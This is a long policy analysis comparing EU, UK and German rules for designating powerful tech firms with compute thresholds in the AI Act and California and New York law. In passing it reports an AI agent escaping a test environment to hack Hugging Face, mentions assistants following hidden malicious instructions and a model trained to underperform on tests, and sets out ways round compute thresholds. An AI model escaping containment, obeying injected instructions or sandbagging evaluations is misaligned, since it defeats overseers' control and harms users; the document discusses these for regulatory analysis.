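The designation includes AI Overviews and AI Mode, a conversational way of using Google Search. It leaves out the Gemini assistant, which the CMA said it would keep under review as the market developed. The result is close to the EU's, but the CMA chose the scope itself and did not have to fit Gemini into a category Parliament had written years before. An AI assistant or a model sold to developers could count as a digital activity without being a search engine or a virtual assistant.

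Leaving out Gemini was reasonable in 2025 because Google was challenging ChatGPT in assistants, and its power in search was not evidence that it had the same power there. But the designation lasts until October 2030 unless the CMA changes it. If people moved from Google Search to Gemini before then, Google could keep its audience while the designated activity shrank. If they moved to ChatGPT instead, the forecast about Google would start to look wrong.

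The CMA also designated Apple and Google for their mobile platforms later in October 2025. All three designations concern businesses in which the companies had been strong for many years. They are good evidence that the British test can identify established power, but they do not yet show that it can identify new power early.

### Germany's test for whole companies

Germany's law has the broadest scope of the three. Section 19a of its competition act, in force since January 2021, applies to companies of "paramount significance for competition across markets". The Federal Cartel Office, the national competition authority, considers whether a company is dominant in any market, its financial strength and other resources, its vertical integration and related businesses, its access to data, and how far other companies depend on it to reach suppliers or customers. The office does not have to find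 every factor present.

A declaration covers the whole company, but the law's prohibitions apply only once the authority takes a further decision to ban particular conduct. Designating too broadly therefore does less harm, because a company designated by mistake does not immediately have to change how it behaves.

The authority made its declaration on Microsoft on 30 September 2024, after investigating for about eighteen months. It found that the growing use of cloud services and AI had strengthened Microsoft's position and linked its products more closely. Microsoft had built its position in AI through its own products and partnerships. The authority was concerned about the combination of AI with Microsoft's existing products, because a company that already uses Windows, Office and Azure can get Microsoft's AI through all three.

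The declaration applied to all of Microsoft, so it covered Azure and the Copilot assistant more than two years before the Commission designated Azure. The authority did not have to decide whether Copilot was a virtual assistant or count its users. A company-wide declaration is therefore better suited to AI products that keep changing and spread across a company's other services.

In April 2024 Germany's Federal Court of Justice upheld the authority's declaration on Amazon. It held that the authority need not prove a concrete danger to competition. It is enough that a company has strategic and competitive means that create an abstract potential for harm. This test is almost purely structural, and it is closer to the idea of risk-relevant power than the DMA's user thresholds are, although the court was still considering harm to competition.

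The test would probably miss a powerful company with a single product. The phrase "across markets" fits conglomerates, and the authority's first five declarations concerned Alphabet, Meta, Amazon, Apple and Microsoft, all of which are also gatekeepers under the DMA. An AI company whose model ran inside thousands of hospitals and banks might qualify because so many sectors depended on it. But the law also requires significant activity on multi-sided markets or networks, which connect different groups of users, and a company that only sells access to a model could argue that it doesn't do this.

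German declarations last five years once they are final. Alphabet did not appeal against the first, made at the end of 2021, so that declaration was due to expire in early 2027 unless renewed. A DMA designation has no such expiry date. To renew a German declaration, the authority has to make its case again, with evidence from a market that AI may have changed since the last declaration.

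## What designation obliges a gatekeeper to do

A DMA designation brings its duties automatically, unlike a German declaration. After a six-month compliance period, the gatekeeper must follow Articles 5 to 7 of the act for the listed service, whether or not a practice harmed anyone. It cannot defend a breach by arguing that the practice made the service cheaper or better. It must also show that it complies, partly through an annual public report.

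### The duties

The three articles contain more than twenty duties, and a further one on acquisitions is in Article 14. These are the main groups:

| Group | What a gatekeeper must do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data use | Get consent before combining personal data from different services | Microsoft offers a less personalised LinkedIn to people who refuse |
| Self-preferencing | Rank its own services by the same rules as other companies' | Google may not favour its own hotel results over a rival's |
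| Interoperability | Let other companies' products work with some of its own | Other messaging apps can connect to WhatsApp |
| Portability | Let people move their data elsewhere, free and in real time | Someone can send their Google search history to another company |
| Switching | Make it easy to change default settings and remove apps | iPhone owners choose a browser from a list in random order |
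| Acquisitions | Tell the Commission before buying another digital company | Amazon would have to report buying a small AI start-up |

The duty on acquisitions only gives the Commission information. It does not by itself let the Commission block a purchase.

The ban on using business users' non-public data to compete with them will apply to AWS and Azure from June 2027. Amazon, for example, will not be allowed to use the private data a start-up generates on AWS to build a rival product. In the 2026 review, some respondents told the European Commission that the ban should also stop gatekeepers from using such data to improve their AI.

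These duties have a few narrow exceptions. The Commission can suspend a duty if, because of exceptional circumstances outside the gatekeeper's control, complying would threaten the viability of its EU business. It can also grant exemptions on grounds of public health or public security. Some duties have limits of their own. For example, a gatekeeper that opens its operating system to others may take strictly necessary and proportionate measures to protect the system's integrity.

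Many of the duties in Article 6 require a result without specifying how to achieve it. Google must give other companies "effective interoperability" with Android, but the act does not list the features or the technical methods. The Commission can set these details through specification proceedings, which should take six months and end in a binding list of measures. The Commission does not assess in these proceedings whether the gatekeeper has broken the law, so it cannot use them to impose a fine, but it can fine a gatekeeper that later ignores the measures.

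### Fines

The Commission can fine a gatekeeper up to 10% of its worldwide annual turnover, or up to 20% if it repeats the same or a similar breach within eight years. The Commission can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover until the company complies. After three non-compliance decisions in eight years, it can open an investigation that may end in an order to sell part of the business.

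The Commission has imposed four fines so far:

| Announced | Company | Breach | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 April 2025 | Apple | Restricting app developers from directing customers to cheaper offers elsewhere | €500 million |
| 23 April 2025 | Meta | Making people choose between combined data for advertising and a paid subscription | €200 million |
| 23 July 2026 | Google | Favouring its own services in search results | €460 million |
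| 23 July 2026 | Google | Restricting developers on Google Play from directing customers to offers elsewhere | €430 million |

Google was fined under the DMA for the first time when it received penalties totalling €890 million. Axios' *EU hits Google with $1 billion antitrust fine* (2026) places this after Apple's and Meta's fines, so it was not the first DMA fine, as it has sometimes been called.

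The search decision shows how little the Commission has to prove about effects. According to PPC Land, the decision identifies nine Google services, including a solitaire game, that ranked more favourably than comparable ones from other companies. The Commission had to show this difference in treatment, but not that it caused other solitaire games to lose players.

Even so, the case took 28 months. The European Commission's *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026) records that the investigation opened on 25 March 2024, less than three weeks after Google's duties began, and that Google had 60 days to comply after the ruling. How the ruling applies to Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode was still under discussion. The two fines came to about 0.3% of Alphabet's 2024 turnover of $350 billion, so a gatekeeper might find it worthwhile to delay compliance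 and pay. A repeat breach can bring a higher fine, which makes delay less attractive the second time.

### Android and rival AI assistants

About 60% of mobile users in the EU have Android devices. On these devices Gemini can respond to a spoken command, read what is on the screen and act inside other apps. Most of these functions have been closed to rival assistants, even when the user has installed one.

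The Commission opened specification proceedings on 27 January 2026, published draft measures on 27 April and adopted its decision on 16 July. The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* page on AI services lists 11 features that Google must open, in four groups:

- **Starting the assistant:** a long press on the home button, and a spoken "wake word" that works even when the screen is off.
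- **Understanding the situation:** data that other apps store on the device, signals about what the user is doing, and live input from the microphone, camera and screen.
- **Taking action:** sending instructions to other apps, operating those apps in a separate window as a person would, and changing the device's settings.
- **Using the device's resources:** Google's AI models on the device, the hardware needed to run a rival's own models, and permission to keep working in the background.

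Google must provide all this free of charge, including on Android devices from other manufacturers, and all of it must work as well for rivals as for Google. An assistant does not have to be the user's default to qualify. When Google adds a new function to one of the 11 features, rivals must get it at the same time as Google's own services. Users decide which assistants may use which features.

Most of the measures must be in place by 1 August 2027. Google has another year to let several assistants listen for their own wake words at the same time. The draft had set deadlines in early 2027, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026).

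The final decision also lets Google restrict five of the features to assistants that meet privacy, security and integrity standards. The five features include operating other apps and reading the data they store. Google must publish its final terms and start accepting applications by 1 May 2027, and each assessment may take no more than four weeks.

Wolters Kluwer strongly criticises this scheme. The five features are among the most valuable to a rival, and Google approves the bodies that certify its competitors. An assistant must be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks", which is difficult to measure. Google can also temporarily suspend a certified assistant if it has consistent evidence of practices that could cause immediate harm to users. In an earlier decision on Apple, the Commission refused to let a gatekeeper choose who benefits from interoperability.

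The criticism of Google's role is persuasive, since Google would gain from a slow or strict test. But some kind of test is justified, because an assistant that can read a web page and operate a banking app might follow malicious instructions hidden in the page while the user isn't watching. Headphones that connect to an iPhone pose much less risk, which may explain why the Commission treated Apple differently. A public body could have run the scheme, which would have removed most of the conflict of interest.

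The draft decision required public versions of Google's regular progress reports, but the final decision automatically requires one only for the last report on each feature. Rivals will therefore find it harder to spot problems before the deadline.

### Search data for rivals, including chatbots

The second decision of 16 July requires Google to share data on what people searched for, which results it showed them, how it ranked the results and which ones they clicked. A search engine improves by learning from such data, and Google, with more than 90% of the European market, has far more of it than anyone else.

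Google had to offer this search data from March 2024, but its first version was almost useless. The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* page on search data reports that Google removed 90% to 100% of unique queries and excluded AI chatbots. The dataset had no meaningful uptake. The Commission spent two years in talks with Google before deciding that specification proceedings would be faster.

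Under the new terms, chatbots with a search function can apply for Google's data. A company must have offered search in the EU for at least two years, or be less than two years old and have raised more than €50 million. It also needs at least 50,000 monthly EU users. ChatGPT's search function, which already had EU users in October 2024, seems to qualify. Google must start sharing the data in January 2027, and each company can receive it for up to five years.

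Recipients may use the data only to develop and improve their search services. They may not use it to train general-purpose AI models or to copy Google's results systematically. A chatbot company could therefore use it to help its assistant find better web pages, but not to train the main model that writes the answers.

Privacy was the hardest problem. In 2006 AOL released supposedly anonymous search records, and journalists identified some users from their sequences of searches. Google must remove names, account details and exact times, and suppress queries that contain rare terms. It may share a record only if at least 1,000 users have the same combination of location, device type and language. The draft had set this figure at 50, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The European Commission Hits the Nail on the Head*. Google may link at most three searches by the same person.

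Wolters Kluwer points out that a query made entirely of common words can still be unique. For example, someone who knows the family might recognise the search "my brother the dentist is leaving his wife". Recipients must therefore keep the data in a separate computing environment and pass an independent audit at least once a year. AI models must be evaluated before release to check that they do not reproduce the data.

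The price is based on Google's cost of sharing the data, plus a limited return. Wolters Kluwer argues that this pricing gives Google little reason to overcharge but a strong reason to delay, because the fees are trivial compared with the threat from a better competitor. Google's first version of the data makes this argument plausible. Google may be able to charge an extra margin to a search engine large enough to meet the gatekeeper thresholds, so ChatGPT might have to pay more if it reaches them.

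The US think tank ITIF's *Comments to the European Commission Regarding Proposed Measures for Google Search Data* (2026) object that rivals will free-ride on Google's work, which will discourage innovation in search. The five-year limit, the delay of at least seven days and the ban on copying results partly address this objection, and Google keeps its algorithms. But the objection is partly valid for a company like OpenAI, which could afford to pay more than the cost of sharing.

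Google has appealed both decisions to the General Court, arguing that they weaken privacy and create security risks (Telecompaper, *Google appeals EU orders on AI access and search data*). On search, it says rivals could see personal queries that are not sufficiently anonymised (Sood, 2026, *Google is pushing back against opening up Android AI and Search*).

### The WhatsApp case

At almost the same time, the Commission dealt with a similar problem under a conduct test. On 15 October 2025, Meta announced it would ban rival general-purpose AI assistants from the interface that businesses use to reach people on WhatsApp. The ban took effect for existing assistants on 15 January 2026 and left only Meta's assistant, Meta AI.

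Meta was already a gatekeeper for WhatsApp, but none of the DMA's duties clearly covered the ban. The duty to open a messaging service benefits only other messaging services, the duty to open an operating system does not cover WhatsApp, and the rule on fair terms of access does not cover messaging. The Commission therefore had to use Article 102.

The European Commission opened an investigation in December 2025. In February 2026 it sent Meta its first charges and announced that it might intervene before the investigation ended (*Commission notifies Meta of possible interim measures*, 2026). Meta restored the rivals' access in March, for a fee. The Commission decided that the fee had the same effect as the ban, sent further charges in April, and on 9 June ordered Meta to restore free access.

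Interim orders of this kind require less evidence than a final decision. In *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026), the European Commission found that, "at first sight", Meta was dominant in consumer messaging apps across the European Economic Area and was abusing that position. It also found an urgent risk of serious and irreparable harm to competition among AI assistants. The Commission still has to prove the abuse to reach a final decision against Meta.

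| | Android (DMA) | WhatsApp (Article 102) |
|---|---|---|
| Market definition and dominance | Not needed | Needed, at first sight |
| Harm to competition | Not needed | Urgent risk of serious and irreparable harm |
| Opened | 27 January 2026 | December 2025 |
| Decision | 16 July 2026 | 9 June 2026 |
| When rivals get access | By August 2027, with one part in 2028 | Within five working days |
| How long it lasts | While Android remains designated | Until the final decision, or June 2029 at the latest |

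Both decisions took about six months, but the conduct test produced results more than a year sooner. This is surprising, since speed was a main reason for the DMA. Rivals will have waited almost three and a half years, counting from March 2024, when Google's duty on Android began.

The comparison is a little unfair to the DMA. The obvious remedy for Meta was to restore access it had provided a few months earlier, while Google has to build and test new ways for rivals to access its operating system. Google had never opened most of the Android features to rivals, so an abuse case would probably have been harder to win and would have raised the same engineering problems.

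Interim orders are also rare. This was only the second since the current power was introduced in 2004, according to Hausfeld's *Reaching tipping point*. The first was against the chipmaker Broadcom in 2019. Competition authorities in Italy and Brazil had secured exemptions from the WhatsApp ban before the Commission opened its case, and a complainant contrasted their speed with the Commission's delays (Tech Policy Press).

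Meta called the order "regulatory overreach" (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). It objected that OpenAI and other very large companies would get free use of a product that many European companies pay for. This is a reasonable complaint about the price, but it does not explain why Meta first banned the assistants altogether. In the full decision, published in October, the Commission also rejected Meta's argument that technical pressures justified the ban, according to MLex. Meta had already appealed in August (Slaughter and May).

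### Do the duties work?

The European Commission gave several figures in its 2026 review to show that the duties were having an effect. After phones began offering a choice of browser, the small browser company Aloha reported a 250% increase in new users. Firefox's daily users on iPhones doubled in Germany and France. About 40 companies had connected their products to the gatekeepers' data portability tools.

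These figures are less impressive than they sound. The browser companies reported their own growth, and a large percentage increase can mean few new users if a company had few to begin with. The Commission counted "thousands" of people using the portability tools, while the services involved each have tens of millions of users. The choice screens also needed enforcement to work properly. The Commission investigated Apple for more than a year over the design of its screen and other settings, and closed the case after Apple changed them.

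The evidence on consent is better. At some gatekeepers, more than 45% of users refused to let the company combine their data, and in some situations up to 90% did. Before the DMA, many of these people probably had no real choice. The figures suggest that people use a right when a company has to ask them, whereas few look for a portability tool.

The Commission says it has evidence that gatekeepers dropped problematic plans because of its scrutiny, but outsiders can't easily check this because abandoned plans leave little public evidence. Counting only the visible changes would be a mistake, though the Commission also has an interest in concluding that its own law works.

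Many respondents to the review thought enforcement was too weak and slow, and accused gatekeepers of complying with the wording of the rules while defeating their purpose. Some gatekeepers argued that the DMA imposes high costs on them and others, and that the EU should repeal or substantially change it. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament* (2026) acknowledges the costs and the problems that slowed progress, but concludes that digital markets have become fairer and more contestable.

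That conclusion seems better supported for fairness than for contestability. People and businesses have options they did not have before, but there is little evidence that the DMA has weakened any gatekeeper's main position. Google still has more than 90% of the search market, by the Commission's figure. Two years may be too short to expect otherwise, especially since the search data meant to help Google's rivals has been of little use.

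### What the duties would do about a dangerous AI system

The duties on portability and switching would help if a widely used AI assistant started to act against its users' interests or to seek power. People who can take their data and leave depend less on the assistant, and dependence is a large part of risk-relevant power. A government would also find it easier to order a shutdown if users could switch to another assistant.

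Switching helps only if the alternatives are different. Several assistants with different names may run on the same model, and if the fault is in that model, switching between them does not avoid it. The DMA does not require a gatekeeper to tell people whose model a rival product uses. Someone also has to notice the problem, which may be difficult if the system hides it well.

The rules on data would limit how much one company's AI can learn about each person, but users can consent to having their data combined, and many do. Data portability gives people more control over their data, but it may also give more AI systems a detailed picture of their lives. For example, the Commission's review praises a company called Fabric, which helps people collect their data from gatekeepers and share it with other services, including AI agents.

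Interoperability involves the largest trade-off. The Android decision ends Gemini's near-exclusive access to the most powerful functions of hundreds of millions of devices. This is clearly an improvement if the main danger is that one company's assistant becomes impossible to challenge. But the decision does not reduce what Gemini can do, and it lets more AI systems read people's screens and operate their apps. That could increase the danger if it comes from any capable agent with that kind of access.

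None of the duties limits how capable an AI system may become, requires safety tests before release or ensures people can stop it. The duty to report acquisitions might alert the Commission when a gatekeeper buys an AI company, but the Commission would be looking for effects on competition. The public security exemption frees a gatekeeper from a duty and does not impose any safeguards.

The certification scheme for Android comes closest to a safety rule. An assistant may have to meet standards on security and agentic risks before it can use the five restricted features, and Google can suspend an assistant that threatens immediate harm. But the scheme is for other companies' assistants, and Gemini already has the access they are applying for. This leaves Google to decide whether to cut off a dangerous assistant, when its own may have the most users.

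## Thresholds already used in AI safety law

The EU's *AI Act* (2024) requires companies to test the most advanced AI models for dangers, which the DMA does not. Both laws use numerical thresholds to presume that a model or company is covered, and the company can rebut that presumption. The AI Act's threshold is based on training compute, the number of computing operations used to train a model, which the law treats as a stand-in for capability. California and New York also use training compute, but they combine it with the developer's revenue.

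### From 10^25 operations to systemic risk

The rules apply to general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Some of these carry "systemic risk", meaning a risk specific to the most capable models that could affect the whole EU, for example through harm to public health or security. Articles 51 and 52 classify them as follows:

1. A model with "high-impact capabilities" carries systemic risk. The law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, each of which is a single piece of arithmetic such as an addition.
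2. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that the model will cross it.
3. The developer may argue in its notification that the model, exceptionally and because of its specific characteristics, presents no systemic risk.
4. If the developer fails to demonstrate this, the Commission rejects the arguments and the classification stands.
5. The Commission can designate other models on wider criteria, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. The developer can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

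Ten thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips, running at about 40% of their top speed, would need roughly a month to perform 10^25 operations. Developers often estimate training compute with a simple formula:

> C ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters, the model's adjustable values, and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) it is trained on. Each token takes about two operations per parameter to process and another four to adjust the model. Meta's Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations, almost four times the threshold.

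The Commission likes this measure because, under the formula, a large model trained on little data and a small model trained on a great deal can have the same C, so one threshold covers both. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) call training compute an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities, but the most suitable one at present.

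A compute threshold also has an advantage over the DMA's presumption, because regulators can learn about a model before anyone has used it. Companies have to reserve chips long before a large training run, as the AI Act's recitals point out (Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*), so a developer usually knows in advance that a model will cross the threshold.

All of this applies only to general-purpose models, which the Commission also identifies partly by compute. It normally counts a model as general-purpose if training took more than 10^23 operations and the model can generate language, or images or video from text. The test has exceptions both ways. A model trained with 10^24 operations is not general-purpose if it only transcribes speech, plays chess or predicts the weather.

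Most of those exclusions are harmless. But the rules would presumably also exclude a model trained only to design proteins or viruses, however much compute it used. Some people who worry about catastrophic risk consider such models among the most dangerous.

### Designating a model below the threshold

Annex XIII of the act, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists the wider criteria: the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the training compute, the kinds of input and output, the results of capability tests, the model's reach in the EU market and its number of registered end users. The capability tests can consider how autonomously a model works and which tools it has access to. The European Commission says in its FAQ that autonomy or tool use can be decisive for the models behind AI agents.

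Under the AI Act's criterion on reach, the Commission presumes that a model has a high impact on the internal market if its developer has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU. The DMA uses the same figure but counts only active business users. Under the AI Act, a business that registered and never came back might still count.

The AI Act's threshold differs from the DMA's more in its consequences than in its number. Passing 10,000 registered business users settles only one of the AI Act's seven criteria, and the Commission still has to judge whether the model's capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. However, the count is well suited to companies that sell models to other businesses, since a bank that builds its helpline on Claude would be one registered business user.

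The AI Act is ambiguous about whether the Commission could designate a mediocre model just because it is popular. The act defines systemic risk as specific to high-impact capabilities, but one of its recitals also accepts a significant impact on the market due to reach. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, argues that the law allows reach to count. It proposes that large providers report how many people use each model every month.

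Röttger and colleagues make an argument about bias. If a chatbot leans slightly against AI regulation whenever somebody asks about it, one conversation hardly matters, but millions could shift public opinion, even if the model isn't especially capable. They think such harms are almost certainly occurring already, but they also write that reach alone "does not plausibly cause catastrophes".

That conclusion applies only to reach measured as the number of people who interact directly with a model. It excludes models that run in critical places such as hospitals, power grids and banks. A model with a few thousand users there could matter more than a popular chatbot, but neither the 10,000 figure nor a monthly user count would show this.

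### The two laws side by side

| | Digital Markets Act | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| What the Commission classifies | A company, for a listed service | A model |
| Measure | Turnover or market value, users and years | Training compute |
| What the law presumes | The company is a gatekeeper | The model has high-impact capabilities, and so systemic risk |
| Time to notify | Two months | Two weeks, sometimes before training ends |
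| Rebuttal | The company fails at least one of the three criteria | The model exceptionally presents no systemic risk |
| Second route | Market investigation | Designation on the Annex XIII criteria |
| Main duties | Open up access and data, make switching easier | Test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents, protect it from theft and attack |
| Who can change the figures | Parliament and the Council | The Commission, by delegated act |
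| Highest fine | 10% of worldwide turnover, or 20% for repeated breaches | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |

The Commission can adjust the AI Act's compute threshold without a new law, which makes sense for a measure that may go out of date within a couple of years. The Act's fines are much lower than those under the DMA. However, the Commission can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall one of these models, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*.

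### What the Commission has done so far

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, mainly to simplify it. The European Commission's *Article 51* and *Article 52*, which give the text as of 27 July, mark no changes to either article, so the presumption still starts at 10^25 operations.

One of the amendments moves towards supervising companies. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, now has sole oversight of an AI system if the same company or group made both the system and the model inside it (CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026)). The office can therefore examine OpenAI's models together with most of the products OpenAI builds on them.

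The duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. During that year, the AI Office received information from developers and discussed with them how to comply. In its account of the period, the Commission does not mention designating any model on the wider criteria. The act also requires the Commission to publish and maintain a list of models with systemic risk.

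On 24 August the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information. Developers with systemic-risk models received additional questions (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*), so the classification already has practical effects.

The AI Office is small for its job. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reports that it had 145 staff, of whom 34 worked on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission had asked for 38 more staff. Chloé Touzet of the campaign group SaferAI wanted the office to concentrate on the few companies that build the most capable models. A structural test should help it do so, provided the test covers only a few companies.

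In July 2026, an AI agent running on two OpenAI models broke out of a restricted test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. According to a *New York Times* analysis summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), it is unclear how the AI Act applies to the breach, because the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release. OpenAI may have had to notify the Commission about the models before release, but notification alone would not give the Commission power over how the company tests them.

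### California and New York

The leading US laws start from a model's training compute but place the heaviest duties on large developers. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in September 2025. It calls a model a frontier model if its training used more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU figure. Its test for a "large frontier developer" has two parts:

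> L = (C > 10^26) ∧ (R > $500 million)

C is the compute used for at least one model, including later fine-tuning, and R is the combined revenue of the developer and its affiliates in the previous calendar year. A developer that meets both conditions is covered automatically, with no rebuttable presumption and no need for the state to issue a decision.

Every frontier developer must publish basic information about a new model and report critical safety incidents. Large developers must also publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Large developers must also regularly send the state a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from their internal use of these models. The DMA cannot apply to a model that a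 company does not release, and the AI Act applies to it only partly.

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE, in June 2025. That version covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute for frontier models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December on condition of amendments that brought it close to California's law.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE, with the agreed amendments |
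|---|---|---|
| Model threshold | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations |
| Company threshold | $500 million in revenue | $500 million in revenue |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 |

These laws easily cover Anthropic, unlike the DMA's user thresholds. But because of the revenue condition, a company that earned little would avoid the heavier duties, however large a model it trained. Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, was worth about $32 billion in April 2025 and had no product to sell. The DMA's drafters anticipated this problem and let market value substitute for turnover, but Safe Superintelligence would still have fallen short of the €75 billion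 threshold.

### Proposals in Congress

The figure of 10^26 comes from President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required developers to report training runs above it. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal used the same figure in the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which they introduced in September 2025. The bill would require developers to submit systems above the threshold to a Department of Energy testing programme. Developers that released a system without taking part would face fines of at least $1 million a day. The bill has no revenue condition, so coverage depends only on the model. It will lapse if this Congress does not pass it by early January 2027.

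Soares reports that after the Hugging Face incident, lawmakers also proposed requiring a "kill switch" that would let developers suspend or shut down models that pose severe risks. Congress would still have to decide which developers the requirement covers, and a training compute threshold would be the easiest to copy from existing law.

### Should the law regulate the company or the model?

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), published by the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, argues for classifying companies. It suggests regulating developers that spend a very large amount on AI research and development, for example $1 billion a year. The rules would cover how the company works as a whole, so regulators would not have to decide model by model.

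One reason is that much of the danger arises before a model is released or between one model and the next. A company can protect its research poorly against theft, or use an unreleased system to help build the next one, and neither problem is tied to a particular product. The Hugging Face incident, a year after the paper, is a good example because the models were still in testing, but OpenAI was clearly a company whose testing mattered.

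Spending is also harder to shrink than the compute behind one model. A developer that finds a way to train an excellent model with a tenth of the operations will probably spend the savings on more research. A high spending threshold spares universities and start-ups, which might otherwise have to check every model against a technical definition.

The *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by a group of experts at the governor's request, was sceptical of general thresholds for developers because a company with few employees may build a very capable and potentially dangerous model, while a huge firm in an older industry may do little with AI. This is a strong objection to thresholds based on staff or total revenue. It is weaker against a threshold based on AI spending, which would exclude the huge firm, though the small company could still fall below it.

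How much that matters depends on who reaches a dangerous capability first. If the largest spenders do, supervising them gives everyone else some warning. The warning may be short, because smaller developers have often caught up within about a year. A published model also cannot practically be recalled. A test applied to companies would do little about this later spread.

Classifying companies is also difficult in practice because a company might book AI spending as general engineering or divide it among subsidiaries. California's rule on affiliates and the DMA's concept of an undertaking both address the use of subsidiaries. How a company books its research is harder to police, since only the company knows what its engineers worked on.

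SB 53 seems like a sensible compromise in most respects. Its compute threshold excludes large companies that do not build advanced AI, and its revenue threshold exempts small developers from the heavier duties. But its large-developer test misses any company that does not meet both thresholds.

### How well compute tracks capability

The California report considered compute the most attractive available measure of cost, but advised lawmakers to combine it with other measures for most purposes. It also warned them against copying a figure just because other laws use it. Lawmakers seem to have followed the advice about combining measures more closely than the warning about copying, since both state laws now use the 10^26 figure.

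The main difficulty with a compute threshold is that training keeps getting more efficient. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that pace continued after the AI Act entered into force in August 2024, a model that needed 10^25 operations at that time would need about 9 × 10^23 by December 2026, less than a tenth of the threshold.

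The rate may not apply to every model. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested many of the improvements separately and found that they have helped small models far less than large ones. If so, a developer with few chips has benefited less than average, and a threshold should take longer to fail.

It has arguably failed already, though. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released its V3 model in December 2024 and reported results comparable to those of leading American models. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the formula above, that is 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU threshold. A month later DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built from V3 that rivalled OpenAI's best at the time. The Commission could designate such a model under Annex XIII, but it would have to make the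 case itself.

Training runs keep growing, so a fixed threshold covers more and more models. Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028. Most of them will be far behind the best models of that year. An office with a few dozen enforcement staff would struggle to supervise them all closely.

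Raising the threshold would exclude models that are no longer remarkable, but it would also miss more of the efficient, dangerous ones. Lowering it would catch more of those but also cover more unremarkable models. Kumar and Manning also looked at a relative threshold, which would cover every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. Their median forecast was that it would cover 14 to 16 new models a year, a manageable number. But a dangerous model doesn't become safer when a rival trains a bigger one, so a relative threshold works better for deciding whom to supervise most closely than for deciding what is safe.

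The Commission could also measure capability directly. A study in its *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* proposes combining a model's scores on several standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming into a single number. Principal component analysis, a statistical method, sets the weights by finding the combination that best separates stronger models from weaker ones. The regulator then chooses a reference model, and any model that scores above it counts as having high-impact capabilities.

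Testing capability gets closer to what the law is about, but it loses the early warning that compute provides, because nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. The tests also become less useful as models improve. The best models now get nearly everything right on MATH and HumanEval, two of the study's examples, so these tests can no longer separate a very good model from an exceptional one. A company could also train a model to do badly on the tests. Compute is probably still the better first filter, with capability tests used for doubtful cases.

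### Ways around a threshold

Distillation is probably the easiest way to stay below a compute threshold. A developer generates answers with a large "teacher" model and trains a smaller "student" model on them. Under the AI Act's recitals, the developer has to count the compute used to generate such data, but apparently not the compute used to train the teacher.

Suppose a developer trains a student model with 50 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens of ordinary text, which takes 3 × 10^24 operations. A teacher model with 400 billion parameters then generates a trillion more tokens, at about two operations per parameter for each token, which adds 0.8 × 10^24. Training the student on those tokens adds 0.3 × 10^24. The total is 4.1 × 10^24, well under half the EU threshold, because it excludes the operations used to train the teacher, even if there were 10^26 of them. A student seldom matches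 its teacher on everything, but it may come close on the skills the developer selects.

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 also covered models distilled from a frontier model, if the compute for them cost more than $5 million. Enforcing a rule like this requires evidence of which model a developer distilled from. That evidence is hard to get when the developer is abroad or has collected the original model's answers through ordinary paid accounts.

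A developer can also move computing from training to use. Reasoning models generally do better the longer they work on a problem before answering, but this work does not count as training compute. A model that is harmless when it answers in a second might be dangerous when a thousand copies work on one problem for a week, yet its developer would report the same training compute in both cases.

Companies probably don't do any of this to avoid regulation. Distilled models are cheaper to run and longer reasoning gives better answers, so developers had good reasons for both before these laws existed. A regulator that looked only for deliberate evasion would therefore miss most of the problem.

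## Does market position show dangerous power?

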